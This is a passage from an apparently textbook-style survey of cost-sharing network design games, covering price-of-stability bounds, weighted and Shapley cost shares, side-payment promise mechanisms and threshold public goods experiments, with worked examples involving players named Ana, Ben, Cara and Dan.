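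If a fourth player joins that link, they pay 12/4 = 3, and the link's contribution rises by 3. If one of the three users leaves instead, they save 4, and the contribution falls by 4. So when one player changes route, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. The other users' costs also change, but the potential does not include those changes.

If players who can gain by changing route do so one at a time, each change lowers the potential, so no arrangement of routes can recur. There are only finitely many arrangements, so the changes must stop, and they stop only when no player can gain by changing route.

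The potential also limits the cost of the equilibrium that the players reach. With k players, each link contributes at least its cost and at most H(k) times its cost. If the players start from the cheapest network, then

cost of the equilibrium ≤ its potential ≤ potential of the cheapest network ≤ H(k) × cost of the cheapest network.

The price of stability is therefore at most H(k). This bound grows slowly, from 2.08 for four players to 2.93 for ten, 5.19 for a hundred and 7.49 for a thousand.

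The proof doesn't use the shape of the network, so it also applies to players who share any other kind of resource. It still works if a link can take only a limited number of users, or if its total cost rises with use but each extra user adds no more than the one before. If links also have a delay proportional to their number of users, the limit becomes 2H(k).

Players can take a long time to reach an equilibrium. Anshelevich and colleagues construct games in which the players' best moves simulate a binary counter. Each extra digit in the counter requires three more players and roughly doubles the number of times players switch strategies. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium below a given cost is NP-hard.

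### Four players leave a shared line

The H(k) limit cannot be lowered when links run only one way. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan all need a connection to the same exchange. Their private lines cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and a common line, which all four can reach for free, costs 1.04. The cheapest network is the common line, for which each would pay 0.26. But Dan can save 0.01 by switching to his private line, and Cara would then save by switching to hers.

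| Who leaves | Share of the common line | Price of private line | Social cost afterwards | Potential afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 0.26 | – | 1.04 | 2.167 |
| Dan | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 2.157 |
| Cara | 0.347 | 0.333 | 1.623 | 2.143 |
| Ben | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2.123 | 2.123 |
| Ana | 1.04 | 1 | 2.083 | 2.083 |

Each departing player lowers the potential by exactly the amount they save, but by the end the social cost has doubled.

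There is no other equilibrium, because if j players used the common line, each would pay more than 1/j, and at least one of them could switch to a private line costing 1/j or less. The price of stability is therefore 2.083/1.04, or about 2.00. It approaches H(4), about 2.083, as the price of the common line falls towards 1. With k players, the price of stability in the same construction approaches H(k).

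If players could choose their own contributions, they could build the common line in equilibrium, as they can with the cheapest network whenever all players share a destination. Each player would pay at most the price of their private line, and these prices add up to 2.083. Ana could pay 0.50, Ben 0.25, Cara 0.17 and Dan 0.12. The equal split rules this out because it can't charge Ana more than Dan. A fixed rule can therefore remove a good equilibrium in one network, even though it can create one in another.

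The worst equilibrium can be far more expensive. In the earlier example with two separate paths, all k players can be stuck on the expensive one, so the price of anarchy is k. As with free contributions, this is the maximum for any network.

### Links that run both ways

The four players' problem disappears if traffic can use every link in both directions. Ana's traffic could then travel for free to the start of the common line, from there to Dan's computer, and then along his private line. All four could share Dan's line for 0.0625 each, which would be both an equilibrium and the cheapest network.

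Two-way links don't solve the problem entirely. Suppose Ana and Ben can each buy a line to the exchange for 2, and a link between them costs 1.02. The cheapest network is that link and one of the lines, for 3.02. If they use Ana's line, Ben pays 1.02 for the link and 1 for his half of the line, so he buys his own line for 2 instead, and the total rises to 4. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that the price of stability never exceeds 4/3 for two players with a common terminal, and the ratio in this example approaches 4/3 as the cost of the link falls towards 1.

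With more players, the gap between the proven limits and the worst known examples is wide. *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (Disser, Feldmann and colleagues, 2012) gave the first limit below H(k) that holds for any number of players, but only by a fraction of order 1/k⁴. *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani, 2014) lowered the limit to about H(k/2) for large k, which is about 0.69 less than H(k).

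The proof compares the equilibrium with the lowest potential to k hypothetical arrangements, one for each player. In Ana's arrangement, every player follows the cheapest network to Ana's starting point, takes her equilibrium route to her destination, and then follows the cheapest network to their own destination. None of these arrangements can have a lower potential than the equilibrium, and combining the k comparisons gives the new limit.

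The table shows the limits for different settings. In the rows with a common destination, all that is known is either the order of growth or that the limit is some constant.

| Two-way networks | Worst known price of stability | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any network | 2.245 (by 2012) | about H(k/2) (2014) |
| Common destination | 1.862 (by 2013) | order of log k/log log k (by 2013) |
| Common destination, no link between two nodes without players | 1.818 (by 2013) | a constant (2016) |
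| Common destination, a player at every node | 1.818 (by 2013) | a constant (2013) |
| Three players | 1.571 (2012) | 1.634 (2011) |
| Two players | 4/3 | 4/3 |

For a million players, H(k/2) is about 13.7, roughly six times the ratio in the worst known game. In *A Characterization of Undirected Graphs Admitting Optimal Cost Shares* (2017), Harks, Huber and Surek still called it an open question whether the ratio stays below some constant.

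The limit for a common destination comes from Li, in *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*. Starting from the cheapest network, players switch until they reach an equilibrium. Let m be the largest number such that links with at least m users account for at least half of the equilibrium's cost. The proof limits this cost in two ways:

- If m is large, many players share the expensive parts of the network, so the potential is high relative to the cost. Since the potential can't have risen above its starting value, the equilibrium costs at most 2H(k)/H(m) times the minimum.
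- If m is small, the proof uses a tour of the players along the cheapest network. Each player could go to the next player on the tour and then follow that player's route. Since nobody gains by doing so, links with few users can't be too expensive. The equilibrium costs at most 4m(m + 1) times the minimum.

Both limits apply, and the smaller is at most of order log k/log log k. The constants are large, however, so these formulas guarantee an improvement on H(k) only when there are more than about 10²⁰ players.

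In *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design* (2013), Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli proved the constant limit for networks with a player at every node. Their proof also starts from the cheapest network. When a player adds a new link of cost w, anyone who joins that player's route would pay at most w/2 for the link. Nearby players therefore gain by joining, and they stop using any links they had added earlier. The expensive new links end up far apart, which keeps their total cost within a constant multiple of the cheapest network's cost.

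This works only if nearby players have similar costs to begin with, so the proof schedules extra moves that even out costs and lower the potential. The proof can't rely on the potential alone because, as Bilò and colleagues note, Kawase and Makino had shown that the cost of the equilibrium with the lowest potential can exceed any constant multiple of the minimum cost, even with a player at every node.

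The extra moves are harder to arrange when an equilibrium passes through nodes that have no player and lie outside the cheapest network. In *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games*, Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi (2016) solve this problem for the case where no link joins two nodes without players. They add the shortest link at some of the nodes without players to the cheapest network, so that they can compare these nodes' costs with those of nearby players.

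### When heavier users pay more

In the weighted version of the game, each user pays a share of a link's cost proportional to their weight. This may seem fairer, since a company that sends three times as much traffic pays three times as much. Suppose a link costs 12, and Ana has weight 1 and Ben weight 3. If Ana joins first, she pays 12 and Ben then pays 9, for a sum of 21. If Ben joins first, he pays 12 and Ana then pays 3, for a sum of 15. A potential function must rise by the amount each player pays on joining, so it would have to rise by both 21 and 15 to reach the same outcome, and therefore none can exist. Under the equal split, the sum is 18 in either order.

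Anshelevich and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists for two players with different weights by multiplying what each player pays on joining a link by that player's weight, then adding the results. Suppose a link costs 12, Ana has weight 1 and Ben has weight 3. The total is 1 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 39 if Ana joins first, and 3 × 12 + 1 × 3 = 39 if Ben does. Because the order doesn't affect the total, every move that lowers a player's cost also lowers the total, so an equilibrium exists. This argument fails for three players because the order can then change the total. If Cara, with weight 1, joins after Ana and Ben, the total is 41.4, but if Ben joins after Ana and Cara, it is 39.6.

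Anshelevich and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Roughgarden that weighted games with three or more players may have no pure equilibrium. This example, constructed here, shows how. Links 1 and 2 cost 40 each, and links 3 and 4 cost 20 each. Ana needs either links 1 and 3 or links 2 and 4, while Ben needs either links 1 and 4 or links 2 and 3. Cara always uses link 1 and Dan always uses link 2. Ben has weight 3 and the others have weight 1. Each cell lists Ana's cost, then Ben's.

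| | Ben uses 1 and 4 | Ben uses 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana uses 1 and 3** | 28, 44 | 25, 45 |
| **Ana uses 2 and 4** | 25, 45 | 28, 44 |

Ana and Ben always share exactly one link. Sharing a cheap link saves Ana 15, because her payment falls from 20 to 5. Sharing an expensive link saves her only 12, because Cara or Dan already pays half of it. Ben saves 5 on a cheap link and 6 on an expensive one. Ana therefore prefers to share a cheap link and Ben an expensive one, so whichever kind they share, one of them wants to switch. If all the weights were equal, both would save the same amount by sharing a given link, so they would agree on which kind to share.

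Even when an equilibrium exists, H(k) no longer limits the price of stability. Suppose four players with weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 can share a line that costs 1 or buy private lines for 0.50 each. The heaviest player would pay 8/15 of the shared line, which is more than 0.50, and so leaves. The next heaviest then faces a share of 4/7 and leaves too, and eventually all four have private lines, at a total cost of 2. With k players whose weights keep doubling, the price of stability is k/2. For twenty players it is 10, compared with at most 3.6 under the equal split.

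### Limited capacity and divisible traffic

A game can still have a potential function when the number of users is limited. In *Capacitated Network Design Games on a Generalized Fair Allocation Model*, Hanaka, Hirose and Ono (2021) study players who each choose one route between the same two points. A pure equilibrium exists if the network has room for everyone.

But the price of anarchy no longer has any limit, because players may block one another from cheaper routes. In the paper's example, two players travel from s to t, and each link has room for one. Suppose links a–b and b–c cost 100 each and the other five cost 1 each. The total is 5 if the players take s–a–c–t and s–b–t, but 204 if they take s–a–b–t and s–b–c–t. In the second case, neither can switch, because every other route contains a link that the other player is using.

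In *Computing Equilibria in Integer Programming Games with Shared Constraints* (Hao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), each player sends several units of traffic and can split them between routes in whole units. Links have limited capacity, and players share the cost of each link in proportion to the units they send over it. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium.

One reason is that the number of units acts like a weight. In the example with no equilibrium, suppose Ben has three units to send and everyone else has one. If he splits his traffic, he pays for links on both routes, which costs him at least 70, against 45 or less if he doesn't. He therefore never splits it, and the game still has no equilibrium, even with unlimited capacity.

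Capacity can cause a further problem on parallel links between the same two points. A player who sends all their traffic over one link cares only about its price per unit. When such a player switches, the new link's unit price falls below both its previous level and what the player was paying per unit on the old link. In a list of unit prices sorted from lowest to highest, the first entry to change therefore always falls, so switching can never return the players to an earlier arrangement.

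With unlimited capacity, players have no reason to split their traffic across parallel links, because each link's unit price falls as they send more traffic over it. But limited capacity can force them to split it. When a player then moves one unit to another link, the price rises for the units left on the first. The player may accept a higher price on one link in return for a lower price on another, so the argument about the list of prices no longer works.

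Hao and colleagues tested their method on 3,300 network, packing and similar games. The method found the cheapest equilibrium in all but 43, and proved that 16 of those 43 have no equilibrium. In 15 of the 16, all players have equal amounts to pack into identical containers, which is equivalent to sending equal traffic over identical parallel links. Researchers previously knew of only one such case.

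### Rules that guarantee an equilibrium

A designer who wants shares to reflect weights can use a different rule, which charges each player their average payment in an imaginary lottery. The lottery removes a link's users at random, one at a time, until only one is left to pay the full cost. At each step, a player's chance of being removed is proportional to 1 divided by their weight.

When only Ana and Ben share a link, Ben still pays three quarters of its cost. But if Cara also uses the link, he pays 9/14 instead of 3/5. In the example that had no equilibrium, he now saves about 4.29 by sharing an expensive link, less than the 5 he still saves by sharing a cheap one. He and Ana therefore both want to share a cheap link, and the game now has an equilibrium.

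These charges are called weighted Shapley values. With equal weights, the users of a link split its cost equally. The generalised form also allows strict priorities, such as a fixed order in which the highest-priority user of each link pays the link's full cost.

Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman studied rules that always cover the exact cost of each link and base a player's share only on who uses that link. They proved that generalised weighted Shapley values are the only such rules that guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game. The designer can therefore choose only the weights and priorities, unless they can tailor the rule to a particular network.

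### What the designer needs to know

Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant proved that a suitable cost-sharing rule can lower the price of anarchy to 2 in two-way networks with a common destination, according to Harks, Huber and Surek.

Under a priority rule, the first player in the order buys the cheapest route to the destination. Each later player can connect to any earlier player's node and use that player's route for free, so in equilibrium they pay at most the distance to the nearest earlier player, or to the destination if that is closer. A designer who knows the network can order the players so that the next one is always the closest to the destination or to a player already in the order. The total cost is then at most that of the cheapest set of direct routes that connects all the players to the destination. This is at most twice the cost of the cheapest network, because a tour of that network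 uses each link only twice.

If the designer has to fix the order without knowing the network, a similar argument gives a weaker guarantee. Take the j players who pay the most, and let x be the smallest of their payments. Any two of these players must be at least x apart, because otherwise the later one could have connected through the earlier one for less. The cheapest tour of these players and the destination therefore costs at least jx. It also costs at most twice as much as the cheapest network, so x is at most 2/j times the minimum cost. Adding up these limits for all k players gives a price of anarchy of at most 2H(k). For 100 players, this is about 10.4, compared with up to 100 under the equal split.

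Harks, Huber and Surek also cite Christodoulou and Sgouritsa's result that the ratio can be of order log k even if the designer knows all the distances but not which nodes will have players. When links run only one way, the price of anarchy can be k under any of these rules.

The best equilibrium is easier to improve. Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant show that when all players share a destination, a designer who knows the network can always choose a rule that makes the cheapest solution an equilibrium, even with one-way links. The rule could charge the four players who abandoned the common line 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.12, the amounts they might have contributed voluntarily.

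*Achieving Coordination in Non-Cooperative Joint Replenishment Games* studies retailers that share the fixed cost of joint orders, where information matters in a similar way. Under the equal split, the price of stability can grow with the number of retailers. If the rule uses weights based on what each retailer pays to hold stock, the price of stability is at most 1.25. But if these holding costs are private, the best achievable price of stability grows with the difference between the highest and lowest holding cost rates. Unlike in the connection game, a pure equilibrium always exists under proportional shares, whatever the weights.

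### When suitable shares can support the cheapest network

If players have different destinations, even a designer who knows everything may be unable to make the cheapest network an equilibrium. Harks, Huber and Surek give an exact test. For a given network, the designer looks for shares that meet three conditions:

- The shares of each link add up to no more than its cost.
- If a player switches to another route, the shares they stop paying come to no more than the full price of the links they add.
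- All the shares together cover the cost of the whole network.

If such shares exist, the rule can charge players those shares and, as in the last section, charge anyone who switches the full price of the links they add, so nobody gains by switching. Otherwise, no rule of this kind can make the network an equilibrium, because a player never has to pay more than the full price of a link they add.

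In the two-player example where the equal split raised the cost from 3.02 to 4, suitable shares bring it back to 3.02. Ben pays 1.02 for the link to Ana and 0.90 towards her line, and Ana pays the remaining 1.10. But in another two-player network that Harks, Huber and Surek describe, the cheapest solution costs 22, while the players' alternatives limit their payments to 9 and 12, so the payments fall at least 1 short under any rule. With the worst possible link costs, the best equilibrium in a network of this shape costs at least 15/14 times the minimum.

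With two players on a two-way network, whether this can happen depends on the network's shape and where the players' terminals are. Harks, Huber and Surek identify nine patterns of paths between the terminals. Suitable shares can make the cheapest solution an equilibrium for every set of link costs if and only if the network contains none of these patterns. Rings and other series-parallel networks never contain them, and neither do networks in which no loop has more than six links. Some planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links, do contain them. Harks, Huber and Surek characterise only the two-player case and leave the general case open.

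## Promises to pay for another player's action

Players can also change one another's costs themselves, without a designer to set a fixed rule. In Jackson and Wilkie's two-stage game, they make binding promises to pay one another before they act, and a promise can depend on what everybody does. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' second-stage choices are in equilibrium after any promises, and nobody can gain by changing a promise, given how everyone would then play.

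*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows the effect of promises to pay in a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's, and higher numbers are better.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get −1. Suppose each promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating.

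| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

If both players cooperate, their payments cancel out. Neither gains by defecting any longer, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because each player is now indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Promises of 1.10 would make cooperating the better choice for each player, so both would cooperate whatever they expected of each other.

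It is harder to say whether players would choose to make such promises. The answer depends on which promises they can make.

### Letting the other player name the price

Suppose only Ben can buy a good that also benefits Ana. Having x units is worth 2√x to each of them, and a unit costs 1. Ben buys one unit on his own, but four would be best for the pair.

If Ana paid half the price of each unit, Ben would buy four. But she would also be paying towards the one unit he would buy without her help, so her best offer is a third of the price, at which he buys 2.25 units.

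In *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed*, Varian (1994) proposes a "compensation mechanism" in which Ana names the amount Ben receives per unit and Ben names the amount Ana pays per unit. Ben pays a penalty if his number differs from hers. He then decides how much to buy.

Ben's number affects his own payoff only through the penalty, so he matches Ana's. Ana can raise Ben's subsidy without raising her own price, and wants to whenever another unit is worth more to her than that price. If both named 0.30, Ben would buy about two units. Another unit would then be worth about 0.70 to Ana, so she would name a higher number. The only stable number is 0.50, at which Ben buys four units.

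| Arrangement | Units | Ana's net benefit | Ben's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben pays alone | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana's best subsidy per unit | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| Compensation mechanism | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana pays a lump sum for exactly four units | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, Ana offers Ben just over 1 if he buys four units, and nothing otherwise. Jackson and Wilkie confirm that promises can support the efficient outcome when only one player's action affects the other, as when a steel mill pollutes a laundry. Ana would prefer her offer to the compensation mechanism, so someone else would have to set the mechanism up.

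Varian's mechanism also requires players to know the benefits and costs they impose on one another. For example, Ben has to predict Ana's number, which depends on what the good is worth to her. Varian finds that naive players can reach the same result by adjusting their numbers step by step. He also gives a version for three or more players in which a third player names the price between two others, which makes the penalties unnecessary.

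Promises work less well when players don't know one another's payoffs. Suppose an action by Ben is worth 60 to Ana and costs him anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and only he knows the cost. Ana's best single offer is 30, which he accepts 30% of the time, although the action is worth more to her than it costs him 60% of the time. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck (2015) study offers of this kind in *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games*. They prove that no scheme for such games can always be efficient while balancing its payments, making everyone willing to take part and giving them reason to report their payoffs honestly.

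### Matching one another's contributions

Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, studies players who promise to match what others give. The players first announce their matching rates and then choose their contributions.

Suppose Ana and Ben can both buy the good. If each matches the other's contributions one for one, a contribution of 1 buys two units. Another unit therefore costs either of them 0.50, and at that price both want four units. Each pays 2 in total and has a net benefit of 2.

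Neither player gains by announcing a different rate. If Ben lowered his rate, Ana would leave the initial contributions to him and match them, so he would still pay 2. If he raised it to 1.10, Ana would want 4.41 units, and his share of the bill would reduce his net benefit to 1.89.

Guttman's result assumes identical players with perfect information. Danziger and Schnytzer extended the approach in a 1991 paper on implementing Lindahl prices, the personalised charges described earlier. Suppose x units are worth 3√x to Ana and √x to Ben, so four units are still best. If Ana pays 75% of the cost of anything Ben buys and he pays 25% of anything she buys, another unit costs her 0.75 and him 0.25, whoever buys it. Both then want four units. Ana's net benefit is 3 and Ben's is 1, and again neither gains by changing the subsidy they offer.

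### What a player can secure alone

These schemes allow payments only in proportion to contributions. Jackson and Wilkie allow any promise, so Ben can make a better one. If there were no other promises, Ana would buy 2.25 units herself, for a net benefit of 2.25. If she bought four, her net benefit would be 2. Ben can therefore promise her just over 0.25 to buy all four, which leaves him with about 1.75 instead of 1.

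This is Ben's solo payoff, the most he can secure if only he can make promises. If his promises lead to several equilibria, the definition uses the one that is worst for him. Ana's solo payoff is at least 3, because her 75% subsidy is enough to make Ben buy four units. Their solo payoffs therefore add up to at least 4.75, but together they can get at most 4 from the good.

Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with two players, a pure equilibrium of the original game survives exactly when it gives each player at least their solo payoff. The condition is necessary because a player can cancel the other's promises by promising to pay back the same amounts, and can then add whatever they would have promised alone. It is sufficient because both players can promise nothing and, if one of them makes a promise anyway, play whichever equilibrium of the altered game is worst for that player.

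Any other outcome must give each player at least their solo payoff, so no promises can support the purchase of four units. The two-stage game has no pure equilibrium.

The same problem arises in Jackson and Wilkie's simpler public-goods example, where each contribution costs 5, the first is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3. If each promises the other 2 for contributing, both can contribute in equilibrium and end up 2 ahead. But suppose Ben makes that promise and Ana instead promises him 1.10 for every contribution, including her own. The payoffs, with Ana's first, are then:

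| | Ben contributes | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana contributes** | 1.80, 2.20 | −0.10, 3.10 |
| **Ana does not** | 2.90, 0.10 | 0, 0 |

Ana would now owe Ben another 1.10 if she contributed, so she doesn't. Ben still contributes, because 0.10 is better than nothing, and Ana gets 2.90 instead of 2. Each player's solo payoff is 3, and no outcome gives both of them that much. All the equilibria are inefficient, and in each one the players randomise over which promises to make.

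Small differences in payoffs can change the result. In the first prisoner's dilemma, a player who pays the other 1 to cooperate and then defects gets 0, the same as under mutual cooperation. The promises of 1 are therefore an equilibrium of the two-stage game.

### Promises that remove a good equilibrium

Geffner and colleagues use a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, to show how a promise can do harm even if nobody has to pay it.

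| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Go straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight, and this is an equilibrium. Suppose the row player promises to pay the column player 20 in exactly that case. Swerving when the column player goes straight would then give the row player −19 instead of 1, which is worse than a crash. The row player will therefore go straight whatever the column player does, so the column player has to swerve. The row player gets 2 instead of 1 without paying anything, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

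The column player could make the mirror-image promise, so each has a solo payoff of 2, and neither pure equilibrium survives.

Ana and Ben face a similar problem when they are alone on the network and antivirus software costs $60. If one of them installs it, the other expects to lose only $45, so each wants the other to buy. Ana can promise to pay Ben $50 if she installs the software and he doesn't. Installing it alone would then cost her $110, more than the $90 she would lose if infection were certain, so she never installs it and Ben has to. Ben can make the same promise to her. Each can therefore limit their own cost to $45, which would make the total at most $90. But the lowest possible total is $105, so neither of the efficient equilibria survives, although both do under free contributions.

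In the game between two firms with partial protection, where protection costs 190, promises have the opposite effect. They eliminate the equilibrium in which neither firm protects itself, because either firm could do better by subsidising the other's protection. The equilibrium in which both firms protect themselves remains, since no other outcome is better for either firm.

### Three or more players

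A promise is much harder to cancel when there is a third player. Suppose Ana promises to pay $200 to every other player if she breaks an agreement. If Ben is the only other player, he can promise the $200 back at no net cost. If Cara is also playing, Ben would have to promise Ana $400 but receive only $200 from her.

Players can therefore commit themselves to a plan by promising large payments if they depart from it. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with three or more players, every pure equilibrium of the original game survives. Promises can also support any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than in some equilibrium of the original game. In their public-goods example, the two people could both contribute in equilibrium if they brought in a third person with no stake in the game and each promised to pay that person a large sum if they themselves didn't contribute.

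The same kind of promise can also preserve a bad equilibrium. In the line of three computers, Ana would gain by promising Ben $15 to install the $100 software. But suppose each owner has promised to pay each of the other two $200 if they themselves install it. Ben would then owe $400 for installing it, so Ana would have to offer him more than $410. She would get $200 back and his protection would save her $60, so she would still lose money. Nobody gains by withdrawing their own promise either, because nobody is offering them money to install the software.

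Jackson and Wilkie point out that their results for larger groups assume that players don't coordinate their promises. If all but one player could act together, they could cancel the remaining player's promises, as in the two-player game.

### Promises that others can refuse

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, players can make promises without anyone's consent. Yamada's (2003) *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* lets recipients refuse payments, but this alone doesn't restore efficiency. In the public-goods example, if both people contribute, at least one of them gets 2 or less. That person could refuse all payments from the other and offer 1.50 for the other to contribute alone, and would then get 4 − 1.50 = 2.50.

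The result changes if players can make their acceptance depend on the promises others make. With two players, each can then agree to accept payments only if the other has made exactly the expected promises. If either promises anything else, the other refuses that promise and they play an equilibrium of the original game. For larger groups, Yamada also lets promises depend on whether everyone accepts. Efficient outcomes are then possible even if players can't promise more than they have.

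In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) model players who propose contracts, decide which to sign and then act. Players can demand payments in a contract as well as offer them. With two players, every equilibrium that meets a consistency condition is efficient. With more than two, every such equilibrium is inefficient in some situations if players can stay out of the negotiations. Dixit and Olson raised the same concern about voluntary participation.

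Players can also make one promise conditional on another. Goranko and Turrini (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations*, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 4 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If players make offers one at a time, neither wants to go first. To persuade the other to cooperate, a player would have to pay more than 3, which would leave a defector with less than 2. But a player can offer to pay 3 for cooperation on condition that the other promises the same. If the other accepts, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

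*Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (Goranko and Turrini, 2013) treats a series of such offers as bargaining. If players lose nothing by delaying, any division of the highest total can be an equilibrium. Players who always accept the same minimum reach an efficient agreement. If they can change this minimum in response to earlier offers, their agreement may be inefficient. In one example, they agree on 3 each, although another outcome would give one player 4 and the other 3, because each threatens to demand far more if the other departs from the plan.

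If delay reduces players' payoffs, players with fixed minimums who can't walk away agree immediately. When each round of delay reduces both players' payoffs by 10%, the player who makes the first offer gets about 53% of the total.

### Many small promises

In Chicken, a single promise of 20 was enough to remove an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues prevent this by capping the size of promises and spreading them over many rounds:

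1. Each player publicly commits to further payments in particular outcomes. The money can go to other players or be destroyed. A player's new commitments for any one outcome can't exceed a small cap.
2. The players vote on whether to continue. If everyone agrees, they start another round. If anyone objects, they play the game with all the commitments made so far.

In one example, two players choose between A and B. Both get 0 if both choose A, and both get −2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second gets −3, so the second would need a payment to choose B. With a single round of promises, the first player would pay only 1. That would raise the second player's payoff to −2, just enough to make both choosing B an equilibrium, but the second player would still be worse off than if both chose A.

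With a cap of 1 per round, the first player can commit to paying 1 more in each of six rounds, leaving the players with 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, they stop and both choose A. A player who then chose B alone would lose 2, and a single round of commitments can't change any payoff enough to make that worthwhile. Both players therefore do better by following the plan.

The general theorem starts from a non-degenerate equilibrium of any finite game. Non-degenerate roughly means that small changes to the payoffs can't eliminate the equilibrium. More precisely, the players' indifference between the actions they use must fix the probabilities of those actions, and every unused action must be strictly worse. For any division of the highest possible total payoff that gives every player strictly more than this equilibrium does, there is a cap at which the staged game has a subgame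 perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. If players can only destroy money, they can still reach any outcome that already gives everyone strictly more than the original equilibrium.

Non-degeneracy matters because the players need an equilibrium to fall back on. In one of the paper's examples, both players get 5 in an equilibrium, but each is indifferent between two actions. With a tiny commitment, the first player can eliminate this equilibrium and force an outcome where it gets at least 9 and the second player gets only 2.

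For Ana and Ben's $60 software, the fallback can be the mixed equilibrium, in which each expects to pay $60. The theorem then applies to every split of the $105 minimum in which each bears less than $60, including an even split of $52.50 each. With unlimited promises, no pure equilibrium of the two-stage game could reach that minimum.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will choose. Ana would rather bear $46 and leave Ben with $59, while Ben would prefer the reverse. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal division of the gains. Inefficient equilibria remain possible, though players can't end up much worse off than in the original equilibria, because anyone can stop after the first round. The results assume that everyone knows all the payoffs. The proof gives no practical estimate of how small the cap must be, and a smaller cap requires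 more rounds.

### What promises need that contributions don't

Free contributions pay for the action directly, so nobody has to trust anyone to pay later. Promises need enforcement, which Jackson and Wilkie suggest could come from reputation, a bond held by a third party or the courts. They note that a court might not enforce a promise that depends only on the payer's own action, because the recipient has given nothing in return.

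Promises also require more information than contributions do. To collect contributions, someone only has to check that the offers cover the cost. A promise has to reach the recipient in time, and a court can enforce the promise only if it can verify what the recipient did.

A promise can remove a bad equilibrium that contributions leave in place. The earlier action, for example, costs 10 and is worth 4 to its owner and 7 to another player. If the other player can promise the owner just over 6, the owner will act, and the other player will gain almost 1 after paying. When only one player can make promises, inaction is stable only if that player's benefit and the owner's benefit add up to less than the cost.

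This advantage shrinks when many players each benefit a little. In the star with 100 nodes, where protection costs 5 and an infection costs 1, the centre needs just over 4 from others to protect itself. No leaf would gain more than 0.99, so none would promise that much alone. At least five leaves would have to make promises, and each would do so only if it expected enough others to do the same.

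## What people do in experiments with shared costs

When a project is worth more to a group than it costs, but no member would pay for it alone, funding it and failing to fund it can both be equilibria. Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem predicts that the group will fund it if contributors get their money back when the total falls short. Bagnoli and McKee (1991) tested this in the laboratory experiments reported in *Voluntary Contribution Games*. Everyone knew the cost of the project, one another's incomes and what the project was worth to each member. The results supported the prediction that such groups reach efficient outcomes.

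Experiments of this type have given less encouraging results overall. Groups typically succeed only about 40 to 60% of the time, according to Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*

### What helps groups reach a target

The step return is a project's total value to the group divided by its cost. In theory, any step return above 1 allows an equilibrium in which the project goes ahead. In experiments, groups succeed more often when the step return is higher. The step return is only 1.1 for the action that costs 10 and is worth 4 and 7 to two players, but 2.1 for Ben's software, which costs $100 and is worth a total of $210 to the three owners.

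In the ring of 10,000 computers, the same ratio is about 2 for each protected node in the optimum, but only about 1.04 in the wasteful equilibrium with 277 protected nodes. If the laboratory pattern carries over, players would find the wasteful equilibrium much harder to sustain.

Alberti and Cartwright held the step return constant and varied how much money people had relative to the target. Their subjects were 120 students at the University of Kent, who played in fixed groups of five for 25 rounds. Contributors got their money back if their group missed the target, but lost any excess if it passed the target. Groups did best when members had either little or a lot of money relative to the target, and worst in between.

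Suppose five people need to raise 100. If they have 22 each, any four can raise at most 88, so everybody has to contribute. If they have 30 each, four can raise the whole sum, so each person can hope to give nothing, and an equal share would take two thirds of their money. If they have 90 each, free riding is still possible, but an equal share is less than a quarter of what they have. In the middle case, people have a strong temptation to hold back and a real chance that the others will raise the money without them. In the experiment, the groups in the middle case also became less successful over time, but there were only four such groups, compared with five in each of the other treatments.

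According to Alberti and Cartwright, changes in refunds and rebates (the return of any excess) affect how much contributions vary, but have little effect on how often groups succeed. Marks and Croson, in *Alternative rebate rules in the provision of a threshold public good*, compared three rules for the excess: the collector keeps it, returns it in proportion to what people gave, or spends it on further public goods. A refund makes it safer to contribute, but each person still gains by giving less if the others will make up the difference.

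Other results are mixed. Refunds helped in Cadsby and Maynes's experiments but made little difference in Jacobson and Spraggon's game. In that game, contributions brought some benefit even below the target, and almost all groups reached the target. Optional refunds, which people could choose after the group missed the target, did relatively poorly.

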